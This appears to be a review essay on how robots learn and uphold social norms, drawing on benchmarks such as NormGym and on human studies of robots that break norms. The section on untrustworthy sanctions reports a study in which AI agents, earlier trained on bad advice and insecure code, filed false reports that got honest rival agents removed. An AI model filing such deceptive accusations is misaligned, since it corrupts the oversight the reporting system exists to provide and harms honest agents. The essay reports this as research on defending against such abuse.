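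*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with two models. The upper model processes the scene every second, and whenever somebody speaks, and sends the lower model a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which the lower model turns into movements. To train the upper model, Shi and colleagues divided recordings into steps of one to three seconds and used another model to generate remarks that could have prompted each step.

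When someone told a robot clearing a table "that's not trash," it put back the bowl it had picked up. In 20 trials each of clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, commands from the robot's upper-level model matched what people wanted over 40% more often than GPT-4o's did. A single model without the upper level didn't react to remarks made during the task, and a version trained without invented remarks ignored comments like the one about the bowl. A survey from late 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, also recommends a two-level design for robots that must accept corrections while they work.

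The robot also has to follow instructions about how to do a task, such as "go around them" when it is fetching a mug. Many norms are of this kind. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran 684 failed attempts by five models with a correction written for that failure, the same correction reversed, or no correction but new random noise in the robot's movements.

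| Share of failed attempts that then succeeded | Retry without a correction | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The retries had an advantage over the corrected attempts, which reused the random noise that had already led to failure. The comparison with reversed corrections is fairer, and it showed no model doing significantly better with good advice than with its opposite. Adding a second model that gave step-by-step advice during the task lowered success by 12 to 17 percentage points. Hi Robot's lower-level model, by contrast, had been trained on the kind of short command it received.

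Park and colleagues suspect the problem comes from the training data, in which each recording usually has one unchanging instruction even though the movements change. When they added descriptions of the individual movements, models moved in the direction a correction specified about 84% of the time, up from 53% (guessing would give 50%). But this didn't consistently improve task success, and no model could reliably follow more demanding instructions, such as taking a specified path around a transparent barrier. Failure to switch tasks partway through looks easier to fix. Yardımcı cites a method called Wormhole that trained π0.5 on examples of such switches and raised its success rate from about 1% to at least 85%. He also proposes rewarding a robot for following whichever instruction is current, but has not yet tested this.

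### Another room, another resident

In Hi Robot, a spoken correction changes the current command but doesn't update either model. Once the robot has complied, the user can let it resume its earlier task, and nothing in the design would stop it from picking up the same bowl the next day.

A robot could keep written notes of what people have told it, but notes can cause problems. When Yardımcı gave one version of GR00T a long note that only repeated that it contained no instruction, the model's successes fell from 82 to 33 out of 100. Another version, trained with such notes, succeeded 88 times. A note about a norm would also have to be accurate. A vision-language model that wrote notes on the state of a task got the state right in only 34 of 60 images, even with the best of five prompts.

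A correction that changes the weight a robot gives to a feature lasts longer and applies wherever the robot finds that feature. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table also moves closer to the next. A lesson about the wrong feature carries over too, so a care-home robot that attributed the correction to the narrow gap between the chairs would still interrupt people in a wide hallway. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should apply a lesson to a new task.

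Spoken corrections can produce features that are too narrow. If a resident tells the robot not to drive between Anna and Tom, it may add a feature that covers only Anna and Tom. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to add missing features, broaden ones that are too specific and remove irrelevant ones. The system could widen this feature to cover any two people in conversation, but it is less clear that it should, since Anna and Tom may be the only residents who mind.

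Applying one person's correction to other people is harder still. If one resident pushes the robot onto the detour and another pushes it back onto the short path, the two updates cancel exactly, leaving the robot with its original weights and no record of the disagreement. The studies of physical correction described here couldn't test this, because the researchers showed participants the behaviour to teach. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a robot in this situation could ask the people involved to resolve their disagreement. Without a second opinion, the robot can't tell whether the resident who pushed it was upholding a norm or just wanted it out of her way.

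## Inferring a community's rules from who is sanctioned

The robot can get that second opinion by watching other people in the lounge. If it has seen three residents frown at a visitor who walked through a conversation, and someone then pushes it for doing the same, the push is probably a response to the broken norm. Watching others being sanctioned also lets a robot learn norms without breaking them itself. Learning this way is part of normative competence, the ability to infer from social evidence what a community permits and to adjust one's behaviour. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield has done much to develop the idea and co-wrote several of the studies described here.

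### Norms that no training text contains

A model may learn from text that people dislike interruptions, but it can't learn that in one care home nobody sits in the armchair by the window until after lunch. As Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room*, norms also change quickly and are often arbitrary, so what a model learned in training will never cover them all. Text can also mislead. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of children's stories, which some researchers have used to train agents in good behaviour, but which may preserve old-fashioned ideas about parenting.

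*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. A dress code is silly in this sense, while a speed limit is an important rule because it makes other people safer. People may still care a great deal about silly rules and punish anyone who breaks them.

The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. A robot that worked out what arrows are for might reasonably skip the smoke and use any feathers it could find. But the others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, which suggests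 the usual way of making them is a rule and not just a habit. He also keeps apart from the rest of the village, so the arrows may not be the only reason for the mockery.

### What silly rules do for a group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people see whether their group still enforces the important ones. They simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom always punish breaches while the rest never do. In each round the agents pair up, one as the potential victim of a breach and the other as a bystander. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. No agent knows the true share of punishers, and any agent can leave permanently. Silly rules add rounds in which the victim has nothing to gain or lose but still learns whether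 the bystander is a punisher.

Suppose an agent estimates that 60% of the others are punishers, but gives that estimate only as much weight as evidence from two encounters. Meeting a single non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40%, which gives the agent a reason to leave a group that may be sound. If nine rounds involve silly rules for every one that involves an important rule, the agent can correct this kind of unlucky start at little risk.

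In the simulations where 60% of members really were punishers and enforcing rules took little effort, about 75% of the groups with this many silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived. When only 40% of members were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner than groups with few.

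Silly rules help only if they burden members little and members are unsure about one another. When the agents already had plenty of evidence about one another, extra silly rules only added to the burden, and groups with many such rules tended to shrink faster. The model also assumes that anyone who enforces silly rules will enforce important ones too. In a real care home, the resident who guards the armchair may not speak up about a theft.

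In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error while foraging for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison acted slowly, so agents had difficulty connecting the harm with the berry. They were better at learning to avoid the poisonous berry when it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished any agent that ate it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's returns further because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules.

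In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier that learns to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motive to punish whatever the group punishes. Social norms emerged among these agents and, under some conditions, benefited the group.

The distinction between silly and important rules matters most to a robot that can't follow every rule at once. If it treats all enforced rules as equally important, it will compromise on all of them equally, when it should give up the silly ones first. It can't identify the silly rules from sanctions alone, since people can punish a breach of a dress code as severely as dangerous driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that variation between places is one clue, because silly rules can vary for no reason, while important rules usually vary for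 a reason. They leave open what happens to a group when many of its members are robots that ignore silly rules. People might then find it harder to tell whether their neighbours still uphold the important ones.

### From a sanction to a rule

A sanction shows that someone objected to a person's behavior, but not which rule that person broke. A learner can use Bayesian rule induction to infer the rule. It starts with a list of possible rules, gives each a probability, and raises or lowers these probabilities according to how well each rule predicts what happens.

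Suppose tape on the floor of the care home's café marks off a zone. The robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses: nobody may enter the zone, people may enter only after ordering, or there is no rule. It assumes that onlookers object to 90% of breaches and, by mistake, to 1% of permitted acts. First, someone who has ordered walks in and nobody objects. Then someone who hasn't ordered walks in and onlookers object.

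| | Never enter | Enter only after ordering | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of the first event if this hypothesis is true | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability after the first event | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Chance of the second event if this hypothesis is true | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Probability after both events | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

At each step, the robot multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the event under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. It needs both events to infer the rule. If it had seen only the sanction, it would have been almost certain that a rule existed, but "never enter" and "enter only after ordering" would each have had a probability of about 0.50. The entry that nobody objected to lets the robot tell these two rules apart.

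In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested a version of this method without sanctions. Their learner assumes that other agents pursue their own interests while obeying a shared set of norms. If an agent passes up apples it could easily have taken from someone else's territory, that is evidence of a rule against taking them. The reasoning resembles Scobee and Sastry's, which infers prohibitions from what nobody does, but it also covers obligations, such as cleaning a river once it is more than 30% polluted.

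The learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms, which it had to identify from 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods can need millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

The learner also accepted many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. With five real norms, that is about four correct norms and nine false ones. Some of the false ones were near-duplicates of real norms. Others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaner kept the river from ever becoming very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when the river was very dirty and concluded that doing so was forbidden.

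Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with new ones to see whether norms would survive. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because only agents in a particular role had to carry them out, so newcomers had fewer examples to learn from. In another experiment, agents who began without shared norms converged on a common set, and many of those norms were silly.

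### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured normative competence directly. NormAct tested whether models apply familiar norms that nobody mentions, but the 50 norms in NormGym are arbitrary, so a model can't recall them from training. The model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a café with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Any agent that breaks the hidden norm gets a red X for one step, which everyone can see.

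The norms come in four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding the left door.
- Procedure norms govern how they move, such as never on two turns in a row.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue.
- Allocation norms share out seats, doors and space, sometimes by the colour of an agent's shirt.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are breaches to observe. The newcomer is then tested in new runs, where it can't revise its final written belief. Li and colleagues set up these runs so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both parts of its errand without violating the norm.

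| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

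The errands themselves were easy, and Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its joint success when it was given the norm, so its main difficulty was inferring the norm. What the models did learn mostly carried over to other places, such as a bank or a library, where Opus 5 still scored 51.3%. Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. A conventional trial-and-error learner scored at most 12.7%, even after a million practice steps on each norm.

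Fifty people each tried two norms from a sample of 25, so about four people attempted each norm, and Li and colleagues counted only the best result. The human figure of 88% therefore means that at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms, not that people averaged 88%. People can solve most of the tasks, but an ordinary person might do better or worse than Opus 5.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

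The models' written beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then stalled, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Beliefs improved most after a model broke the norm itself, less after it saw others break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most people, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

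In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, it observed other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it revised the inferred rule only when it received a penalty itself. Every violation in NormGym brings a sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to disprove the rule. Even if one breach in ten went unpunished, as in the café example, each of those moves should have cut the odds that the rule existed by a factor of about ten.

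The setup may have contributed to this. A model's memory covered the last ten steps and recorded any sanctions the model itself had received, and a separate list kept its older ones. Sanctions against others appeared only as a mark in the current image. Recording everyone's sanctions equally might have narrowed the gap but probably wouldn't have closed it, because the last ten steps would still have included only about 30 of the 173 moves.

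A care-home robot that learned mainly from its own violations would upset residents once for every norm it had to learn. Real sanctions are also harder to interpret than a red X. Wynn and colleagues note that people often just go quiet or keep away, which doesn't tell the offender what was wrong.

Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. The best training combined choosing permitted actions with judging whether other agents' actions broke the norm, and it raised joint success from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 test runs). Training on judgement alone produced no successes, and no version became much better at learning from watching others. A larger model might benefit more, but nobody has yet shown that this kind of training works well.

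### Copying too much

Learning more from other people's behaviour is also risky because most of what people do has nothing to do with norms. In *Reading the Room*, an AI newcomer answers difficult exam questions in debates with two other agents, which share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm and otherwise send "No response." The 48 norms include writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A newcomer that only remembered the last ten debates rarely learned the norm, even with a leading model. It did much better with an extra component that looked for the norm and edited each message to fit, though success varied widely between norms and models.

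Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol. The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the habits most. Children copy pointless actions too, but they do it less when copying has a downside. To see whether models would do the same, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and added habits that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. With the component powered by Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, correct answers and norm compliance both fell by more than half. The word limit itself may explain some of the drop, because it leaves less room to work through a hard question.

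A similar check in NormGym gave a better result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a door, and in one case it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing. The eight norms were the ones it found easiest, though, and copying the habit may be more common where the model is less sure.

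Even Claude Opus 5, the model with the highest joint success, wrote down rules that didn't exist, such as areas to keep out of. These made up 43% of the separate rules it had written down by the end of its learning. Given its success, many of them must have done little harm on short errands. But in a care home, a robot with several invented no-go areas might take much longer to bring someone a mug, even if it broke no norms.

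### Objecting to other people's breaches

People uphold norms by responding when someone breaks them, and a robot that takes part in a community will sometimes have to respond too. People learn how to respond from their own community. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that metanorms, the norms for responding to violations, vary substantially across societies. A rebuke that residents welcome in one care home may be out of place in another.

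A robot can also weaken a norm by accident. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed people a video in which a man tells a humanoid robot to knock over "the computer". There are two computers, so the robot asks whether he means the left one or the right one. A control group saw him ask the robot to inspect the computer instead. Asking which computer to knock over made the robot seem willing to do it, and viewers became more accepting of the act.

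The robot might still have refused once it knew which computer he meant, but dialogue software typically asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before checking whether the request is acceptable. A care-home robot could make the same mistake by asking "The red one or the blue one?" when a visitor tells it to take someone else's mug. A follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), warns that other parts of a robot's language software may bypass moral checks in the same way.

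It is less certain that the robot's question caused the change in viewers' attitudes. Only one group heard a person order the robot to damage something, and the order alone might suggest that damage is acceptable in that laboratory. A second group that heard the same order followed by a refusal would have helped separate the two effects. Viewers also answered right after a ten-second video, so the study can't show whether the change lasts.

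When a robot does object, it has to choose how polite to be. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, found that people prefer direct, formal objections to indirect, informal ones. Their participants were only 31 students at an engineering university, so Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, repeated the experiment online with 200 people. In the videos, a man waits until his teammate leaves the room and then asks a robot to do something wrong. His requests range from tampering with the codes for collecting their pay to playing a prank on the teammate. The robot objects in one of four styles, which viewers rated from 1 to 7:

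| Style of objection | Harshness | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and direct | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Direct, formal and apologetic | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Informal and friendly, as one of the group | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Viewers thought hints and friendliness, which people often use to soften criticism, worked less well for a robot. One complained that a hint left it unclear whether the robot was saying yes or no. So if someone in the care home reaches for Anna's mug, the robot should probably say something like "I'm sorry, that mug is Anna's" rather than remark on how popular it is.

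Viewers preferred the direct styles whatever the man asked for, although the researchers had expected the best style to depend on the request, with harsher objections for worse behaviour. On average, viewers found the objections to tampering with the codes too polite, which suggests that serious breaches need a firmer objection than any of the four styles provided. The differences between styles were mostly about a point or less. The viewers were also not being rebuked themselves, and people may like directness less when the robot is talking to them.

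Some viewers worried more about what the robot would do afterwards. About 20 of the 200 asked what data it collected or who would see that data, including whether the robot would report the man to a supervisor. Others asked whether it had any authority over the team. A resident might accept a robot's reminder about a mug but object if the robot also told the manager.

### When the sanctions can't be trusted

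Everything so far assumes that people sanction others mostly for real breaches. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when this assumption fails. In their simulations, AI agents compete to market products, run chatbot services or catch fish, and can report one another for breaking norms. In the simplest version, a single report removes an agent. In one set of simulations, half of the agents had earlier been trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to reporting. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, those agents filed false reports against rivals, and honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones.

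The most effective remedy tracked each agent's reliability over time and increased the penalty for repeated false reports. In the best case, it halved the rate at which the system removed honest agents, while still catching as many dishonest ones.

False sanctions would also mislead a robot that uses them to learn norms. Suppose one resident in the café scolds people for half of the things they are allowed to do, and both events in the earlier example depended on her reaction. If the robot knew her habits, it would replace the 1% error rate with 50%. The probability of "enter only after ordering" would then be 0.57 instead of 0.90, and "no rule" would rise from 0.01 to 0.32. If the robot didn't know her habits, it would soon learn rules that the community doesn't have. It could track how often other people support each person's objections, but it would be slow to believe a resident who was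 the first to object to something new.

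## How people react when a robot breaks a norm

A robot that learns from sanctions needs people to object when it breaks a norm. Sometimes they do, but they may also laugh, like the robot more, or silently step out of its way. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers made a robot misbehave on purpose.

### The faulty robot that people liked

In *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), 45 people, mostly students with no experience of robots, each spent about 12 minutes with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The robot asked them questions about robots and then gave them tasks with LEGO bricks, while a researcher behind a bookshelf secretly controlled it. It made no errors with 24 of the people and eight errors with each of the other 21. Four of the eight were technical failures, such as getting stuck repeating the word "yellow". The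 other four were breaches of social norms, such as cutting the person off after 2.5 seconds and ordering them to throw three bricks on the floor.

In a study by Mirnig and colleagues, people rated a faulty robot 4.30 out of 5 for likeability and a flawless one 3.93, but thought the two were about equally intelligent. The researchers attribute the higher likeability to the pratfall effect, in which a person can become more attractive after a blunder. People visibly reacted to 122 of the 152 errors recorded on video, most often with a glance, a smile or a laugh. Nobody refused the robot's order to throw bricks on the floor. Of the 19 people on video, 17 threw them and two bent down to place them on the floor.

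The evidence that errors made the robot more likeable is fairly weak. If the errors had no effect, a gap this large would still turn up about 4% of the time, and the researchers compared three ratings, which made a chance finding more likely. They had predicted this difference, which strengthens the evidence, but they had also predicted two others that didn't appear. Everyone in the faulty group saw both kinds of error, so the effect may have come entirely from the stuck "yellow" and not from the interruption.

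The experiment also didn't measure trust. Mirnig and colleagues cite a study by Ragni and colleagues in which people competed with a robot at reasoning and memory. Participants enjoyed the game more when the robot made errors, but rated the robot less competent and less reliable.

### Cheating, insults and swearing

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, compared different breaches directly. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against NAO. Between rounds 11 and 20, the robot did something unusual the first two times it lost:

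| Group | What the robot did after losing | Share of the person's words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | changed its hand to the winning gesture and claimed the win | 35.5% |
| Insulting | admitted losing, then told the person "you still suck at this game" | 15.1% |
| Cursing | swore, then admitted losing | 10.1% |
| Control | paused to stretch its hand | 6.5% |

People in the control group talked about as much as usual during the two rounds, which made up 6.7% of the game. Those in the cheating group talked significantly more than those in the control and cursing groups, but the difference between the cheating and insulting groups fell just short of significance.

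All three breaches provoked visible emotion far more often than the stretching did. Swearing and insults amused more people than cheating did, but cheating drew more anger, confusion and surprise. After the game, people who had played the cheating robot rated it less fair and less honest than any other group rated theirs. They were also more likely than the control group to describe it as having beliefs, intentions or desires of its own, and one player complained about its "smug attitude".

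The cheating group differed significantly from the control group in how much the robot seemed like an agent, but not from the cursing or insulting groups, so we can't conclude that only cheating has this effect. The robot also repeated its curse or insult word for word the second time, which may have made it sound like a recording. And cheating was the only breach that took a win away from the player.

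Yasuda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Litoiu and colleagues in which a robot changed its gesture to win, lose or tie a game. Every version broke the same rule, but people were most likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win. An obvious motive for the breach seems to matter. In another version of the game, by Short and colleagues, some people played a robot that changed its gesture and others played one that only announced, falsely, that it had won. People saw the changed gesture as deliberate cheating and the false announcement as a malfunction.

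Swearing seems much more forgivable. For *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) made short videos of a wheeled robot bumping a table, knocking over a cup and dropping a pen. After each mishap, the robot stayed silent, made a mild remark such as "Oops", or swore. They showed all the videos to 76 students and later to 98 adults from across the United States.

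Both groups thought the robot was warmer and more competent when it spoke than when it was silent. The students felt closer to the swearing robot than to the mild one and found it funnier, but they also liked it less and felt more discomfort. Both drawbacks disappeared when the researchers left out the one video with a religious swear word. Among the wider group of adults, swearing had no significant advantage over a mild remark, and its drawbacks remained even without that video.

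Shippy and colleagues then had the robot bump into a table while handing gift bags to 52 people on a campus:

| What the robot did after the bump | People who laughed | People who called it relatable | People who reported discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| Said "oops" | 71% | 65% | 41% |
| Swore | 76% | 88% | 35% |

Each group had only 17 or 18 people, so the differences between swearing and "oops" could easily be due to chance, and the test could also have missed a real difference. Participants also varied in whether they liked the swearing, and one told the interviewer, "I actually didn't like it and I am a swearer." A swearing robot would be a poor fit for some settings, such as a care home with religious residents.

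### A robot that steals

People had more to lose in a scavenger hunt at the University of Waterloo, which *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust* (2025) reports. Sixty people, with an average age of about 24, took turns with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, to find objects in a laboratory. They believed that each object they found would earn them $2. With half of them, Fetch followed the rules. With the other half, it committed one breach on each of its last four turns:

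- It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile", which also carried a note asking people not to move them.
- It ran out of time and used up half of the person's next turn.
- It made a loud noise, although other researchers were supposedly doing sensitive audio work nearby.
- It took a cup from the person's own bin with a joke and a laugh, which cost the person $2.

Afterwards, people rated the robot and the game:

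| Average rating (possible range) | Robot followed the rules | Robot broke norms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, as willingness to rely on it (5–25) | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.6 | 35.0 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.2 | 13.3 |

The evidence is strongest for discomfort, where a difference at least as large would occur about 0.3% of the time if the breaches had no effect. The differences in trust and enjoyment only just passed the usual 5% threshold, and those in competence and warmth did not. People who experienced the breaches said that the overrun and the theft, in which they lost something, bothered them more than the ramming and the noise did. They showed more anger and surprise than the other group, but also more amusement. One person was amused by the way the robot knocked the boxes aside, despite being shocked that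 it had ignored the note on them.

Sensors on the hand measured skin conductance, which rises in short peaks when a person is aroused. In the group that saw the breaches, these peaks were more frequent during all four breaches than when the same people had been reading quietly. During three of the four, they were about as frequent as when people had played a fast tablet game. In the group with the well-behaved robot, peaks were about as frequent during the same turns as during quiet reading. Heart rate showed a similar pattern, but the differences from reading were not significant. These results came from only 25 people because of a faulty sensor and other technical problems. Arousal also doesn't show whether someone is angry or amused.

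A more serious problem is that the breaches changed who won. The theft often gave Fetch a narrow victory, and people in that group thought they had lost money. The rule-following Fetch could find at most three of its five objects, so its opponents typically won. Everyone received the same payment, but they learned this only after filling in the questionnaire. Losing to an honest robot might also have spoiled people's enjoyment and made them less inclined to rely on it. A third group that lost to a rule-following robot would have helped to separate the effect of losing from the effect of the breaches. The fixed order of the breaches is a smaller problem. Severity ratings rose with each breach, so the theft may have seemed worst partly because it came last.

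People's view of Fetch's competence probably changed only a little because its theft succeeded and it announced what it was doing, which gave them little reason to think it had malfunctioned. This fits a distinction between a competence breach, which people blame on lack of ability, and an integrity breach, which they blame on bad intent or disregard for a rule. A robot that takes Anna's mug because it can't read the name on it commits a competence breach. If it reads out her name and takes the mug anyway, residents will probably see an integrity breach.

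### When the robot nods and gestures

People may also see the same error differently depending on how the robot otherwise behaves. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Fifty young men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper spoke the same words in both conditions, but it gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men and stayed motionless with the rest.

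Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. In every session he chatted with it for four minutes, then picked the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island. Pepper argued for one he hadn't chosen. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could then change his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, asked him to repeat himself, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices illogically.

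In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, trust in the robot Pepper fell sharply after it made errors, whether it was expressive or motionless. Its influence, measured by how often people changed a decision to match its advice, fell by more than half. A forehead sensor also tracked oxygen levels in two brain regions, one that responds when expectations or norms are broken and one that people use to infer what others intend. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in both regions and they worked together more closely. The researchers didn't find this pattern with the motionless robot.

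Oxytocin is a hormone best known for its role in bonding, but men who had more of it during the expressive robot's errors trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, suggest that the hormone was a sign of suspicion here. They also conclude that people treat an expressive robot's error as a social violation and a motionless robot's error as a mechanical one.

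That may be right, but activity in these regions is indirect evidence of what someone is thinking. Making sense of illogical advice also takes effort, perhaps more when the speaker is nodding and looking at you. The link from brain activity to oxytocin to trust comes from exploratory analyses of about 25 men. In the main experiment, the errors always came last, when people may have been tired. Additional analyses with a varied order gave weak support for the same pattern. Drexel University quotes Krueger as saying that a charming robot pays "a steeper price" for slipping up. The trust ratings alone don't show this, since they dropped sharply for both versions.

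The experiment also combined rudeness with bad advice. People would presumably stop following illogical advice even if it came on paper, so the drop in influence is weak evidence of how they react to being interrupted. To test that reaction, researchers would need a Pepper that interrupts people but gives good advice.

### Liking a robot and trusting it

The experiments seem to conflict because liking a robot is different from trusting it. A resident who laughs when the robot drops a spoon and swears may enjoy its company more, yet be less confident about what it will do if she leaves her purse beside it. The scavenger hunt suggests something like this, since the group that showed more amusement also reported less trust.

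Harm probably explains much of the difference. NAO's interruptions did people no harm, and its insults hurt their pride a little at most, whereas cheating made people lose a round and theft made them lose money. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that the severity of a robot's latest failure was the main influence on how much people trusted it and how intelligent it seemed. Trust also fell more sharply when a failure followed a mild one than when it followed a severe one. The researchers' explanation is that a mild failure leads people to expect any later ones to be mild too. Trust may also have had less room to fall after a severe failure.

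Some people accept a breach because they get something in return. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) had 32 people each prepare a tray for a patient in a simulated hospital twice, once with each of two versions of a robot. An insistent version followed them, offered help when they turned or moved, and asked them to look at it while talking. A restrained version mostly waited until they spoke, turned towards it or reached a difficult step.

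People rated the insistent robot as more intrusive (2.88 out of 5, compared with 1.91), but 14 preferred it, 15 preferred the restrained one and 3 had no preference. Those who chose the insistent robot agreed that it was intrusive but liked the company in an unfamiliar place. Those who chose the restrained one felt less pressured and more independent. The participants weren't nurses, and the robot was their only source of help, so an experienced nurse might have had less patience with it. Still, an average intrusiveness rating doesn't show which robot people want. In a care home, for example, some residents may welcome an uninvited visit from a robot while others resent it.

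All of these reactions could change as people get used to robots. Mirnig and colleagues suspect that some of their participants were patient because the robot was new to them, and none of these experiments lasted longer than a single visit or a short survey. A robot that interrupts a conversation may be funny at first, but the people who live with it will probably stop laughing within a week.

### Whether people blame the robot

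People can stop trusting a robot without blaming it, just as they can with a faulty kettle. To blame a robot, they have to assume that it could have acted differently. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) distinguish judgements about norms from judgements of blame. Norm judgements concern what an agent may or should do, while blame also depends on whether the agent acted intentionally, what its reasons were and whether it could have prevented the outcome.

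Komatsu and colleagues report that in earlier studies about two thirds of people were willing to hold a robot responsible, both for a mild wrong during a conversation and for a choice in a moral dilemma. In the dilemma studies, the rest objected that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that it only follows a program, so its creators are to blame.

The best-known studies use a story in which a mine train with no brakes is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) found that people generally thought diverting the train was permissible, but blamed the human more for diverting it than for doing nothing. By contrast, three later studies in Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found that people blamed a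 robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the train.

Komatsu and colleagues found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed robots more than humans for failing to act. This may be because people can easily imagine why a human would hesitate to kill someone, but find it hard to imagine a robot's reasons. The Japanese participants were more willing to judge a robot at all. In the first experiment, 16% rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement, compared with 32% across earlier American studies.

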